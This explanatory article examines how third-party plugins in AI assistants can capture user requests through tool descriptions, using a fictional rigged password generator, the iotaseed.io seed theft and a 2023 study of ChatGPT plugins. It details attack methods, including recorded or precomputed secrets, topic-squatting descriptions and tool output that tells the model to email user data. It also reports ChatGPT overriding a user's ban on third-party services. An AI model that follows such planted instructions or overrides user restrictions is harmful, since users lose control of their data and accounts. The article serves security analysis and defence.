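# Prompt interception by plugins: how requests such as password generation can reach attacker-controlled code

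## How an assistant decides to answer or to call a plugin

Prompt interception occurs when a plugin captures a request that the user of an AI assistant meant for the assistant's own model or for another service. A plugin is third-party code that the assistant can call, such as to look up flights or read a calendar. Companies also market plugins as apps, actions, tools, skills or extensions. The plugin that captures a request also supplies the answer, so a user who asks for a new password may get one that a stranger already knows.

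Interception is possible because a language model chooses which code handles each request as it arrives. On a phone, the user makes this choice by tapping an app. When a user types a request to an assistant, the model decides whether to answer it directly or call a plugin, and which plugin to call. This decision, known as routing, is based on little more than the conversation and developers' short descriptions of their own plugins.

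To call a plugin, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The model cannot run anything itself, so a program called the host carries out the request. The host connects the user, the model and the plugins. The ChatGPT application and Cursor, an AI code editor, are both hosts.

### One request, from typing to reply

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, set out the sequence for the plugins that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2023. One of their examples is the plugin of Kayak, the travel search site. Kayak supplied two files: a manifest, with the plugin's name, login details and descriptions, and an API specification, which listed the functions on Kayak's server and the data that each one accepts. In simplified form, these were the parts that mattered for routing:

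| Part | What Kayak wrote | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `description_for_human` | Search for flights, stays and rental cars, or get ideas that fit a budget | The user, when choosing plugins |
| `description_for_model` | The same text | The model, when deciding whether to call Kayak |
| Summary of the flight function | "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates" | The model, when picking a function |
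| `origin` field | Text: where the flight starts, approximated if missing | The model, when filling in the call |

Kayak gave its plugin two identical descriptions, one for people and one for the model. The format did not require the two to match, and Iqbal and colleagues point out that a developer could use a mismatch to get users to install something they did not want.

Suppose a user who has enabled the Kayak plugin asks for flights from Boston to Lisbon in May. The host has already loaded the plugin's tool description (text written for the model) and list of functions into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model reads the request with this material and judges whether it needs Kayak. If so, it picks the function whose summary fits and fills in the fields of the schema, the formal list of what the function accepts, such as putting "Boston" in `origin`. The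 platform may add data the user never typed, such as a country and state. Kayak's code then runs on Kayak's own server, where no one else can see it, and sends back a response. The model interprets the response and writes the reply that the user reads.

The developer writes both the description, which influences whether a request reaches the plugin, and the schema, which determines which parts of the conversation are sent with it.

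### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI stopped letting users install its first plugins or start new chats with them on 19 March 2024, and ended the remaining chats on 9 April, according to a notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. It replaced plugins with actions, which had a similar structure and were embedded in GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs too. *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date.

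Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP is an open standard through which AI applications connect to servers that offer tools, so a developer can write a tool once for many hosts. OpenAI adopted MCP, and in December 2025 it invited outside developers to submit apps (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It has since brought back the word "plugin" for a larger package that can include both skills, which are written instructions for a workflow, and apps that connect to outside services (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*).

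The structure of plugins has changed less than the names for them. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host asks each server for a list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each. The specification's example is a weather tool with one field, `location`. The host sends "New York" and gets back a line of text with the temperature and conditions. A server may change its list, so the description a user saw at installation may differ from the one the model receives a month later.

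Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, traced the exchange between host and model in four desktop hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. Each request to the model contains the host's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools that mixes the host's own with those from outside servers. The model compares the tool descriptions and returns the name of a tool with its arguments. The host then runs that tool without an independent check. Li and Gao found that hosts would try to invoke a tool that no longer existed if the model had picked up its name from earlier in the conversation.

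OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* tells developers that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, decide when to call a tool from the metadata they provide. It advises them to begin a description with "Use this when…", to name the cases the tool should not handle, and to test it on requests meant for built-in tools or other developers' tools. If the model picks the wrong tool, the remedy is to rewrite the description. A dishonest developer can use the same process to make a tool run when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Plugins*, the rulebook for published plugins, forbids descriptions that try to sway the model against competitors or that recommend overly broad triggering, but reviewers must enforce this rule because the routing mechanism does not.

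### What a plugin can see

How much a plugin learns depends on where it runs and on what its schema asks for.

In the narrowest arrangement, the plugin receives only its arguments. In a sample call that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the July version of the standard, a search tool receives the word "otters" and the name and version of the application that sent it, but not the sentence the user typed. This is deliberate: the Model Context Protocol architecture page specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. In practice, plugins can receive a little more. Since January 2026, OpenAI has attached an anonymised conversation ID to tool calls, which lets a developer link one call to the next. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that an app may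 also receive the user's IP address, device information and approximate location.

Limiting the arguments sent to a plugin protects the user's other secrets but does little against interception. A password request might reach the plugin as only a length and a set of permitted characters, but the plugin generates the password, so its author can still learn it.

A plugin can also see more of the conversation if its schema has a field for it and the model fills that field in. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires the user's entire query where a few keywords would do. Some tasks do need the whole text, as with a plugin they tried that turned chats into PDF files and received the login credentials that appeared in the chat. OpenAI now tells developers not to request full conversation histories, though it says that "relevant conversation content" may go to an app,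 along with stored memories if the user's settings permit. In the 2023 design, all plugins also worked within one shared conversation, which exposed a user's dealings with one plugin to the others.

A plugin has the widest access when it runs on the user's own machine. An MCP server can be remote, reached at a web address, or local, started by the host as a program on the user's computer. Li and Gao note that desktop assistants inherit the privileges of whoever installed them, including access to files, the network and operating-system services. Unless something confines it, a local server will usually have much the same access. Limiting the arguments sent to it then doesn't protect the user's files, because the program can read them directly from the disk. ChatGPT's desktop application accepts plugins with local MCP apps. OpenAI also allows Codex desktop plugins that the user installs by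 hand to include lifecycle hooks, which run at set moments in a session. Such code can do damage even if the assistant never calls the plugin's tools.

### What counts as prompt interception

A plugin intercepts a prompt when it captures a request that the user meant for the model or another service and returns a result that the user takes for the answer. A shopping plugin that captures requests meant for a rival benefits mostly from the capture, since it now has the customer. When the request is for a password, the plugin benefits almost entirely from supplying the result.

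Iqbal and colleagues call this capture of requests "hijacking" and list it among attacks by one plugin on another. A plugin may take requests meant for a particular competitor, or it may practice "topic squatting", describing itself so broadly or insistently that it receives every request on a subject. Requests that the model should have answered itself don't fit this category well, because no rival plugin loses anything, but capturing them is still interception and may be easier. A password-generating plugin can describe itself accurately, without insistent wording, and a model looking for a tool that matches the request has good reason to choose it.

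Interception differs from prompt injection through a web page because an intercepting plugin can receive a request through ordinary routing, with the model working as designed. In web-page injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page, and the model follows them when it fetches the page for some other task. That attacker has no tool on the host's list and has to make the model depart from what its user wanted. Since an intercepting plugin doesn't need to do this, a filter that looks for hidden instructions may find nothing. The two methods can overlap, because a plugin's description or its response can carry injected instructions. Iqbal and colleagues count both among the ways to capture later requests.

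The problem with the PDF plugin is different. The user wanted a PDF and the model was right to call the plugin, but it sent too much data. A tighter schema or some redaction would help with that, but would not stop a password generator plugin from intercepting requests.

A platform might also divert requests from plugins, either by answering a request that the user had addressed to a plugin or by handing it to a partner's plugin, much as search engines favour their own offerings. Iqbal and colleagues treat this separately, with the platform as the adversary and the plugin as the victim. A defence that gives the platform more control over routing also makes this kind of diversion easier.

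### Who trusts whom

Iqbal and colleagues assume no trust between users, plugins and the platform, because third parties write the plugins and the platform cannot control what a plugin does with data once it has it. A working assistant still depends on a good deal of trust. The user trusts the product whose name they see, and the host acts on the model's choice. The model chooses tools using the developer's descriptions, cannot inspect code on a remote server, and then uses whatever that code returns. In Li and Gao's analysis, an attacker who controlled only the metadata of its own tools, and not the host, the model or anyone else's server, could steer the model's choice of tool and arguments.

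The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications show clearly when a tool runs. Because these are only recommendations, whoever builds the host decides whether to follow them. The desktop hosts that Li and Gao examined ask for confirmation by default but offer an auto-run mode that skips it. Even when a host asks, confirmation is a weak safeguard against interception, because a user who has just requested a password will probably approve a prompt to run a password generator.

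Many users will see no prompt. ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, and OpenAI lets workspace administrators install a plugin for every member, so a user may never have chosen it or heard of it. Hosts can collapse the record of a call, hiding the tool's name, arguments and result. The model rewrites whatever the plugin returned, and the reply appears in the usual window in the model's usual phrasing. A user who sees flight prices can guess that they came from an outside service, but a random-looking sixteen-character password gives no hint of its source. The user has little reason to ask where it came from, since the model could have produced one unaided.

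## What happens when a malicious plugin answers a request for a password

In a fictional example of the attack, Dana is opening an account with a webmail service called Larchmail and uses an AI assistant with a plugin called QuickText. Dana installed QuickText to count words and fix capitalization, and it does both well. It also generates passwords. Dana types, "Make me a 16-character password for Larchmail."

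### From the request to a saved password

QuickText's tool description truthfully offers random passwords, so the model calls the plugin instead of composing a password itself, though a password composed by the model would have weaknesses of its own. That one decision is enough for the plugin to capture the request. The plugin's word counter can still work exactly as described. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can register several useful tools and hide a malicious one among them.

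The model then fills in the fields in QuickText's schema, which are the password's length, the permitted characters and the site. Asking for the site is plausible because sites accept different characters, so the model enters "Larchmail". Zhao and colleagues give a similar example of a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health information on the pretext of preventing allergic reactions.

QuickText returns `v7#Qm!2xRz&9Lp@T`. Zhao and colleagues write that many hosts put a tool's output into the model's context without validating it. Validation would do little here. In its *Reference*, a guide for plugin developers, OpenAI asks them to declare the format of a tool's output so that software can check it, but this password would pass a check for 16 permitted characters. Developers also label each tool as read-only or not, where read-only means that the tool only retrieves or computes information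 and sends nothing outside the conversation. A malicious developer could truthfully apply that label to a plugin that computes passwords the developer can work out later.

The model replies with something like "Here's a strong 16-character password for Larchmail", although it can judge the password's strength only by how the string looks. Zhao and colleagues warn that false information becomes more persuasive when the model presents it in an authoritative voice. The user can't look up whether a password is secret, as they could with a doubtful fact.

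Dana pastes the string into the sign-up form, and Larchmail accepts it. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's 2025 digital identity guidelines, a password that is the only login factor must have at least 15 characters. Sites must also check each new password against a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones, but a newly generated string won't be on it. Dana's password manager offers to save the password, and Dana may never look at it again.

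### Recorded and precomputed passwords

QuickText's author could know the password in either of two ways.

A recorded password is one that the plugin generates randomly and shares with its author. If QuickText runs on the author's server, it doesn't need to send the password separately, because it generates the password there. If it runs on Dana's computer, it has to send the author a copy.

A precomputed password only looks random. Suppose QuickText's author has built a secret key into the plugin and given each installed copy a number. To make a password, the plugin puts the key, the copy number and the site's name through a cryptographic function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The author can repeat the calculation at any time and get the same 16 characters. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, illustrates the principle with the digits of pi, which look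 random but can be predicted by anyone who knows that a generator uses them. An outsider can look up the digits of pi but not the author's secret key.

Precomputing passwords is of little use to the author of a remote plugin, who receives all of them anyway. It is useful when the plugin runs on the user's machine and the host blocks or monitors its network traffic.

### Entropy for the user and for the author

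An honest generator picks each character independently from 94 possibilities (26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals, ten digits and 32 symbols), all equally likely. There are 94^16 such passwords of 16 characters, or about 3.7 × 10^31. The entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number:

16 × log2(94) ≈ 16 × 6.555 ≈ 104.9 bits

An attacker who tested a trillion passwords a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all.

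This figure applies to a stranger. NIST's *Glossary* defines entropy as "the amount of uncertainty that an attacker faces" in determining a secret, so the same string can have different entropy for different attackers. We can calculate it for each attacker using min-entropy, a worst-case measure. NIST's *min-entropy* entry gives the formula as −log2(p), where p is the probability of the most likely value, here the attacker's best guess. For a stranger, p is 1 in 94^16, which again gives 104.9 bits. A plugin author who has a recorded copy is certain of the password, so p is 1 and the entropy is zero.

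The entropy of a precomputed password depends on how much the author knows about the inputs. If the author knows that Dana wanted a password for Larchmail and has copy number 31,007, the entropy is again zero. If the author knows the site but not which of the 2^20 (1,048,576) copies she has, each candidate has a probability of 1 in 2^20 and the entropy is 20 bits.

| How QuickText made the password | Entropy by length and character set | Entropy for the author | Most guesses the author needs | Must the plugin send a report? |
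|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, keeping no copy | 104.9 bits | 104.9 bits | 3.7 × 10^31 | No |
| Recorded | 104.9 bits | 0 bits | 1 | Yes |
| Precomputed, author knows all inputs | 104.9 bits | 0 bits | 1 | No |
| Precomputed, one of 2^20 candidates | 104.9 bits | 20 bits | 1,048,576 | No |

Editing the password by hand adds limited protection. If Dana picks two of the 16 positions at random and puts a different random character in each, there are 120 × 93², or 1,037,880, possible results. That is also about 20 bits of uncertainty for a plugin author who knows the original and suspects an edit. People tend to edit passwords less randomly than this, often by adding a digit or an exclamation mark at the end.

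### Why strength meters and network blocks fall short

A simple strength meter counts the characters and the types of character. The usual formula, as the technology publisher TechTarget explains, is log2(R^L), where R is the size of the character set and L is the length. It gives TechTarget's example, the word "quadrants", 42.3 bits, but an attacker working through a dictionary of 500,000 words would face less than 19. Better meters look for words, keyboard patterns and leaked passwords, but QuickText's string contains none of these. In an appendix on password strength, NIST observes that keystroke logging, phishing and social engineering work equally well on complex passwords and simple ones, and the same is true of a dishonest generator.

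No improvement to the meter would solve this. A password the plugin has recorded comes from the same distribution as one it hasn't, but someone else has a copy. Precomputed passwords do contain a pattern, but nobody can find it in practice without the key if the plugin's author chose a sound cryptographic function. A reviewer could catch the plugin by reading its code, or by resetting it and checking whether it produces the same passwords again. Dana can't run either test with only one password, because both require access to the generator.

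Cutting off the plugin's network access is more promising. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) endorses a list of precautions for coding agents that includes restricting outbound network traffic. If QuickText runs on Dana's computer, blocking its outbound traffic stops it from sending a recorded password directly to its author. It could still send the password indirectly, because a plugin's output can contain instructions to the model. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious memo tool that saves the user's memo and then returns an instruction for the model to email the text to an outside address. A host would therefore also have to control what the model does after reading the plugin's output.

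Blocking network access can't stop the plugin's author from knowing a precomputed password. The author had the key before Dana installed the plugin, so nothing needs to leave the computer. QuickText's only output is the string it returns to Dana, and the host can't withhold that string without refusing the request.

### Linking the password to an account

The plugin's author still has to find the account that the password opens. The tool call may identify it, since the model has already supplied the site's name. The tool could also include a field for the user name, which would look reasonable because many sites reject passwords that contain it. The model could fill in that field if Dana had mentioned an email address earlier in the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature also lets a server ask the user for more information while a tool is running. Zhao and colleagues note that developers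 can word these requests deceptively.

Alternatively, the plugin's author may already know who the user is. Iqbal and colleagues warn that a plugin can require users to log in even when its function doesn't need an account, and so tie their activity to an email address. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT sends an anonymised user ID with each tool call. From the ID alone, the author could tell only that the same person had asked for two passwords. But a tool can also return an error that prompts the user to sign in, and the author can then match the ID to a named account.

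If the plugin's author has the password and the site but can't find out the user name, they could try the password against a long list of known email addresses. If Dana's address is equally likely to be any of 1,024, this uncertainty adds ten bits. That protects her only weakly, because each account receives only one wrong guess, so a limit on failures per account never takes effect. The site would have to detect the pattern across accounts.

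The network block does help here, because it also stops QuickText from sending the arguments to the author. The author can still calculate candidate passwords, but must learn or guess which sites Dana uses and under what names.

### What limits the damage

Login rate limits don't help when the password has zero entropy, because the plugin's author gets in on the first attempt, but they are effective at 20 bits. NIST's guidelines cap consecutive failed attempts at 100, and the software vendor Optro reports that most organisations allow far fewer. With 1,048,576 candidates, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,500 chance of success, so an author with 10,500 victims could expect to get into roughly one account. If a successful login by the real user reset the count, the author could make more guesses over time and the odds would improve.

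Rate limits also stop mattering if someone steals the site's password file. NIST requires sites to salt and hash passwords before storing them, using a method that makes each guess slow. If a guess took a tenth of a second, one processor would need 29 hours to test all 2^20 candidates, but it still could not feasibly guess an honestly generated password.

A second factor protects Dana even from an author who knows the password exactly. Suppose Larchmail texts a six-digit code to Dana's phone at each login, generated without QuickText's involvement. The code has only 19.9 bits of entropy, about as much as the weaker precomputed password, but under NIST's rules it works once, expires within ten minutes and must have a limit on wrong guesses. The author could still lure Dana to a fake login page and ask for the code, so NIST does not count such codes as phishing-resistant.

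If Dana uses a passkey, she doesn't need to request a password, so a malicious plugin can't supply one. Her device or password manager creates a pair of cryptographic keys and gives Larchmail the public one. This helps only if the account has no password left as a fallback.

A password known to the plugin's author may stay valid for years. NIST tells sites not to make users change passwords periodically. Sites must force a change when there is evidence of compromise, but there may be none until the author logs in. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that suspect a plugin to disable it, replace the credentials and review the logs. Dana's credentials include every password that QuickText ever generated, and Dana may not know which those are, because the replies looked like the model's own.

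### API keys, encryption keys and wallet phrases

An API key identifies one program to another. The service that accepts the key usually issues it, so a plugin cannot choose its value. The danger arises when developers create secrets for their own services, such as the key a web application uses to sign its users' login sessions. If a coding assistant gets that key from a malicious plugin, the plugin's author may be able to forge a session for any user without that user's password or second factor. Even with twenty bits of uncertainty about the key, the author could find it quickly by testing every candidate against one genuine session, without making any login attempts.

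Anyone with a copy of an encrypted file can try keys against it at full speed, because there is no login page to limit the guesses. A million attempts is very little work. Changing the key later protects new files but not copies an attacker already has. Cloudflare notes that the session keys for web traffic also come from random numbers, so the encryption fails if the generator's designer can predict its output.

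A wallet recovery phrase is a list of words from which a cryptocurrency wallet derives its keys. Anyone who has the phrase can spend the money, and the owner cannot reverse a transfer. On a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, a thief doesn't need to link the phrase to a person, because they can derive the wallet addresses from each candidate phrase and look up which ones hold coins.

You can't tell whether a wallet phrase is secure by looking at it, any more than you can with a password. Distrust, a security firm, investigated thefts from people who had used `bx`, a command-line wallet tool, to create 24-word phrases. They had asked for 256 bits of entropy and received phrases of the correct length. The firm traced the thefts to a flaw in the tool, with no dishonest operator involved.

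### The iotaseed.io theft

In one documented case, unrelated to AI assistants, the operator of a website that generated secrets knew the secrets it produced. Wallets for the cryptocurrency IOTA use a "seed" of 81 characters, each a capital letter or a 9. A random seed has 81 × log2(27), or about 385 bits of entropy. The wallet did not generate seeds itself. According to Sophos News (2019), new users could write down random characters on paper, run commands in a terminal, or take the output of a password generator and change some characters to 9s by hand. A member of the official forum, norbertvdberg, repeatedly recommended the website iotaseed.io as an easier way.

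On 19 January 2018, IOTA users began reporting that their coins had disappeared. According to the IOTA Foundation's *Seeds, Security and Cybercrime*, everyone affected had used iotaseed.io, whose operator had been collecting seeds since August 2017.

Alex Studer worked out how the site did it, in an analysis that cur.at (2018) reproduces. The site advertised itself as open source and linked to its code, but told visitors to use the website instead of downloading that code. Studer compared an archived copy of the site with a surviving copy of the published code. The files that generated the seeds matched, but in the archived copy someone had hidden a few extra lines in a library for displaying notifications. These lines extracted further instructions from the pixels of a logo, and those instructions made the browser's random number generator start from a fixed number, so its output was always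 the same. Studer opened the archived page several times, on different computers, and got the same 81 characters each time.

Real visitors received different seeds because the server put a different number in the logo for each visitor. In the copy that Studer decoded, the number had 19 digits, so a seed that appeared to have 385 bits of entropy had at most about 63 for a stranger who understood the trick, and none for an operator who had kept the number.

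The seeds were therefore precomputed. Apart from fetching the logo, the page made no network request that could have revealed the scheme. A visitor who loaded the page, then disconnected from the internet before generating a seed, would have been no safer.

The official accounts of the method differ. Europol's *Cryptocurrency IOTA* (2019) says the site's operator stored the seeds "in the background", while Matthew Barber's *Nearly £2 million of stolen cryptocurrency to be paid back to victims*, from the police and crime commissioner for Thames Valley, says they were predetermined. The hidden code supports the second description. Both could be true if the server kept a list of the numbers it handed out, as Studer presumed, because each number was enough to reconstruct a seed.

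Studer could not tell whether the site's owner or an intruder had planted the code, but the courts later established who was responsible. Police arrested Wybo Wiersma in Oxford in January 2019, and he pleaded guilty to theft on the second day of his trial. He received a four-and-a-half-year sentence in January 2023.

Europol put the loss at around €10 million, from more than 85 victims, and the IOTA Foundation put it at over $11 million, but BBC's *Oxford cryptocurrency case* gives £2,156,000 and more than 100 potential victims. Much of the gap comes from the plea. Prosecutors originally alleged about £10 million, but Wiersma admitted stealing £2.1 million on an agreed basis, according to 7BR's *Andrew Wheeler KC and Peter Eguae defend in complex crypto currency case* (2023), from the defence barristers' chambers. By then, police had seized about £2.37 million in cryptocurrency from an exchange,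 and five years after the theft they arranged to return some £1.9 million to the victims.

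## ChatGPT's plugin store in 2023

QuickText is fictional, but real plugins in ChatGPT's first plugin store received requests that users had meant for other services. Iqbal and colleagues found several such plugins in the summer of 2023, and the Kayak example comes from the same study. None of their published cases involved generating a password.

When OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023, it warned that they could help "bad actors who would defraud, mislead, or abuse others", and said it had put safeguards in place. Plugins had to encrypt their traffic with ChatGPT, ask for confirmation before changing a user's data and communicate only through their own web domain. OpenAI also said it would remove plugins that changed. These rules did not limit how broadly a developer could describe a plugin.

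### How the researchers examined the store

The study's main product is a taxonomy of the ways users, plugins and the platform could attack one another, grouped by who attacks whom and by the attacker's goal. The researchers started with attacks known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, then worked out what each party could do to the others. To keep the taxonomy realistic, they revised it as they compared it with the plugins in the store.

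The researchers started with the 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023, added a few later ones, and finished on 31 July. They downloaded the manifests from the store and requested an API specification from each plugin's server. They read these by hand and noted what each plugin offered, what data it collected and whether users had to link an account. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tested the function that concerned them.

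These are the counts that bear most directly on interception:

| What the plugin could do | Number of plugins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Take all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia |
| Take requests meant for another plugin or service | 12 | Lexi Shopper, Jio |
| Take over the model's session | 6 | AMZPRO |
| Collect personal or excessive data | 35 | PDF Exporter, Magic |

The 14 plugins in the first row are about 5% of the 268. A plugin may belong in more than one row, so adding the numbers together could count some plugins more than once. The researchers included a plugin if they judged it capable of the behaviour, whatever its developer intended, so the numbers are not counts of attacks.

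They could also miss harmful plugins, because they could see how a developer described a plugin and what data it requested, but not how it produced its answers. A password generator with an accurate description would have looked harmless even if its developer had rigged how it generated passwords.

### Expedia and travel requests

The clearest example of topic squatting came from the travel company Expedia. In its plugin's text for the model, Expedia wrote that ChatGPT "ALWAYS uses Expedia plugin" to provide recommendations for "ANY user's travel-related queries".

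On 9 June the researchers installed three travel plugins, Expedia, Trip.com and Klook, in one chat and asked about travel. ChatGPT sent the requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. When several plugins offered the same function, ChatGPT was supposed to call the one whose description best matched the request, or all the relevant ones. Trip.com and Klook could not know that they had lost a customer, because ChatGPT never contacted them.

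The wording may have caused this, but the test can't show that it did. The researchers published one conversation and no comparison using a neutral description of Expedia. ChatGPT might have chosen Expedia anyway because its functions suited the questions better, or because the name was more familiar from the model's training. One conversation is also too few to estimate a success rate. Later researchers measured such rates for MCP tools by varying the descriptions and repeating the requests.

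The harm in this case was mainly commercial. The user had installed all three plugins and presumably trusted each to some degree. But someone who wanted to supply passwords could use the same technique, and would benefit from it even if the user had no competing plugin installed.

### Jio, Tira and duplicate plugins

A developer can also target a particular service, either by mentioning a well-known service in a plugin's description or by describing the plugin much as a competitor describes its own. Iqbal and colleagues call this functionality squatting.

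Tira, an online beauty shop, had its own ChatGPT plugin. Jio, a plugin from a separate e-commerce service, let users buy from several shops, including Tira. On 27 July the researchers enabled both plugins and told ChatGPT that they wanted to shop from Tira, but ChatGPT called Jio.

ChatGPT sent the request to Jio, a company the user had not chosen, even though the user had named Tira and enabled Tira's own plugin. Jio could then decide which products to show. A shopper might not have minded, since Jio offered Tira's products. A person asking for a password usually doesn't say who should generate it, so the model has even less information for choosing a plugin.

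Tira's plugin also received requests it could not fulfil. In its description for people, Tira mentioned beauty products, but in the one for the model, it wrote only that the plugin could search Tira's marketplace. When the researchers asked for other goods, such as groceries, ChatGPT sent those requests to Tira. Tira had nothing to gain from grocery shoppers, so the vague description was probably careless, but such a description can capture requests as effectively as an aggressive one.

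In another test with Tira, on 9 June, the researchers also enabled a second shopping plugin, Uniket, and asked for shoes. ChatGPT sent requests to both plugins and listed the same products for each, but the products were not available at the Tira links. The researchers thought ChatGPT had very likely invented Tira's results, though they could not rule out a fault in the plugin. If they were right, a user would have thought the model's invented results came from the shop. This is the reverse of what happens when a plugin intercepts a password request and the user thinks its output came from the model.

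The store also contained duplicates of two plugins, Upskillr and Scraper. One version of Upskillr came from upskillr.ai, whose website offered the same service as the plugin. The other had the same name and files but came from bestviewsreviews.com. Its server did not respond when the researchers tried it, so they could not determine whether someone had copied the plugin maliciously. The taxonomy calls this kind of duplication plugin squatting, and it leaves the model little basis for choosing the original.

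### Lexi Shopper and a request to avoid third parties

The Lexi Shopper plugin recommended products from Amazon, and its developer used the word "Amazon" in the plugin's description. In a test on 9 June, the researchers told ChatGPT not to use any third-party service, but it called Lexi Shopper anyway. The researchers attributed the call to the word "Amazon".

Of all the published cases, this one comes closest to a plugin taking a request meant for the model. The user had ruled out third-party services, so ChatGPT could have answered from its training data or explained that it could not look up current products. The researchers classify it as a request taken from Amazon, which is also reasonable, since a shopper might use those words to mean "Amazon itself, with no intermediary". On either reading, the user had excluded plugins like Lexi Shopper.

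The failure illustrates a problem that Iqbal and colleagues consider fundamental to these systems. Developers define conventional software in a programming language, which leaves little room for interpretation, but they define what a plugin does in ordinary prose, which the model can interpret too broadly or too narrowly. The user's restriction was also prose, so ChatGPT had to weigh one piece of text against another, and nothing outside the model enforced the restriction.

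The Lexi Shopper example only partly applies to password requests. ChatGPT needed a shopping plugin to check what Amazon was selling, but it can produce a random-looking password without help. The study did not test how readily ChatGPT would give a plugin a task it could do alone, so its results don't show how often a plugin like QuickText would have received Dana's request.

OpenAI's current rules against swaying the model's choice of plugin would prohibit Expedia's wording. In its documentation, OpenAI also tells developers to avoid terms such as "best" and "official". These rules would do less about a plugin like Lexi Shopper, whose developer had a legitimate reason to mention Amazon. The developer of a password generator likewise has to mention passwords.

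### AMZPRO and the language of the reply

The AMZPRO plugin helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its developer had instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English. On 27 July, the researchers enabled the plugin and asked ChatGPT, in Urdu, to write a product description for selling shoes on Amazon.

ChatGPT did not call AMZPRO, although the plugin was meant for that kind of request. It wrote the product description itself, in English, and kept answering in English for the rest of the session. Without the plugin, it normally replied in the language of the question.

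ChatGPT loaded every enabled plugin's description in advance, so the model received AMZPRO's instruction even though it never called the plugin. The developer may have wanted only the plugin's own results in English, but had no way to limit the instruction to them.

Iqbal and colleagues classify this change of language as taking over the session because they are concerned that a developer could use the same method for something more harmful, such as extracting the conversation or misleading the user. The AMZPRO test showed that a plugin's description could affect answers the model wrote by itself, but it did not test whether ChatGPT would obey a harmful instruction.

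AMZPRO neither received the request nor supplied the answer, so this was not prompt interception as defined earlier. However, any defence that examines only tool calls would have missed the plugin's influence, because ChatGPT made no call to AMZPRO. In principle, a malicious developer could use a plugin's description to weaken the passwords that the model composes, without the plugin running.

### PDF Exporter and Magic

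With PDF Exporter and Magic, ChatGPT called a plugin suited to the task but also passed on sensitive information. Both cases exposed data, but neither plugin intercepted a request meant to go elsewhere.

PDF Exporter, the plugin described earlier, received login credentials when the researchers used it to save a chat. Its privacy policy stated that it did not collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its API specification to restrict or remove such information. They found a similar mismatch in Reflect Notes, a plugin for reviewing past conversations. Its developer advertised end-to-end encryption, but ChatGPT sent it the conversation without that protection.

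The developer of Magic had made some effort to protect privacy by stating in the plugin's description that ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information such as names or email addresses. On 31 July the researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, and asked it to arrange travel. ChatGPT included these details in its request to Magic.

The researchers compared this with a conversation in which they turned to Magic before sharing any details. They concluded that the instruction did not cover information the user had already given, so ChatGPT could ask for nothing, as instructed, and still send Magic all of that information.

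Magic received an email address that the user had typed before the plugin was involved. Similar exposure could give QuickText's author the email address needed to use Dana's password. As the call to PDF Exporter suggests, a plugin that the user later calls for another purpose may also receive a copy of any password in the chat, even if the password came from an honest source.

### The review process and OpenAI's response

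OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, but Iqbal and colleagues call the process "frail". They cite a public post indicating that a single person reviewed every published plugin.

Researchers also found plugins in the store that appeared to break OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI prohibited developers from putting instructions to ChatGPT in a plugin's responses, but a plugin called AI Agents returned a field named "instructions". OpenAI also prohibited the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin" in descriptions, but the plugin from edX, the online course provider, used both. A plugin called SEO had misspelled words in its description despite a rule requiring correct grammar. These breaches were mostly harmless, but visible in text that a reviewer could read in a minute. A reviewer who missed them would have had little chance of catching a dishonest password generator on a remote server.

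The researchers considered submitting a malicious plugin, which would have been the most direct way to test the review, but decided against it. They feared harming users even if they took precautions, and thought they would learn little, given what they already knew about the process. The study therefore does not show whether OpenAI would have approved a plugin built to attack users.

It doesn't identify any such plugin in the store either. In a December 2023 summary, Iqbal and colleagues emphasise that plugins "could" do these things and say they did not assess whether any plugin was acting adversarially. Bugs, careless data handling or badly written descriptions could explain what they found.

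The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but had determined that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform, and that OpenAI should take them seriously.

OpenAI and the researchers may have been judging different things. When ChatGPT sends a travel question to Expedia, no one has broken into OpenAI's systems, so a security team looking for break-ins might see nothing to fix, even though the user can be worse off. OpenAI also asked the researchers to report problems with the model itself, such as ignoring instructions, through a separate channel, and they did. Lexi Shopper is hard to classify this way because the model ignored the user's instruction and, as a result, sent the request to a third party.

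The researchers also notified the developers whose plugins they discussed. At least one developer had also reported the problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but according to the researchers, OpenAI did not fix it.

A shorter version of the study appeared at an AI ethics conference in October 2024, about six months after OpenAI shut down the last plugin chats. It gives the same counts but omits the Expedia, PDF Exporter and Magic cases. OpenAI has since replaced the models and the store, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT misroutes requests today.

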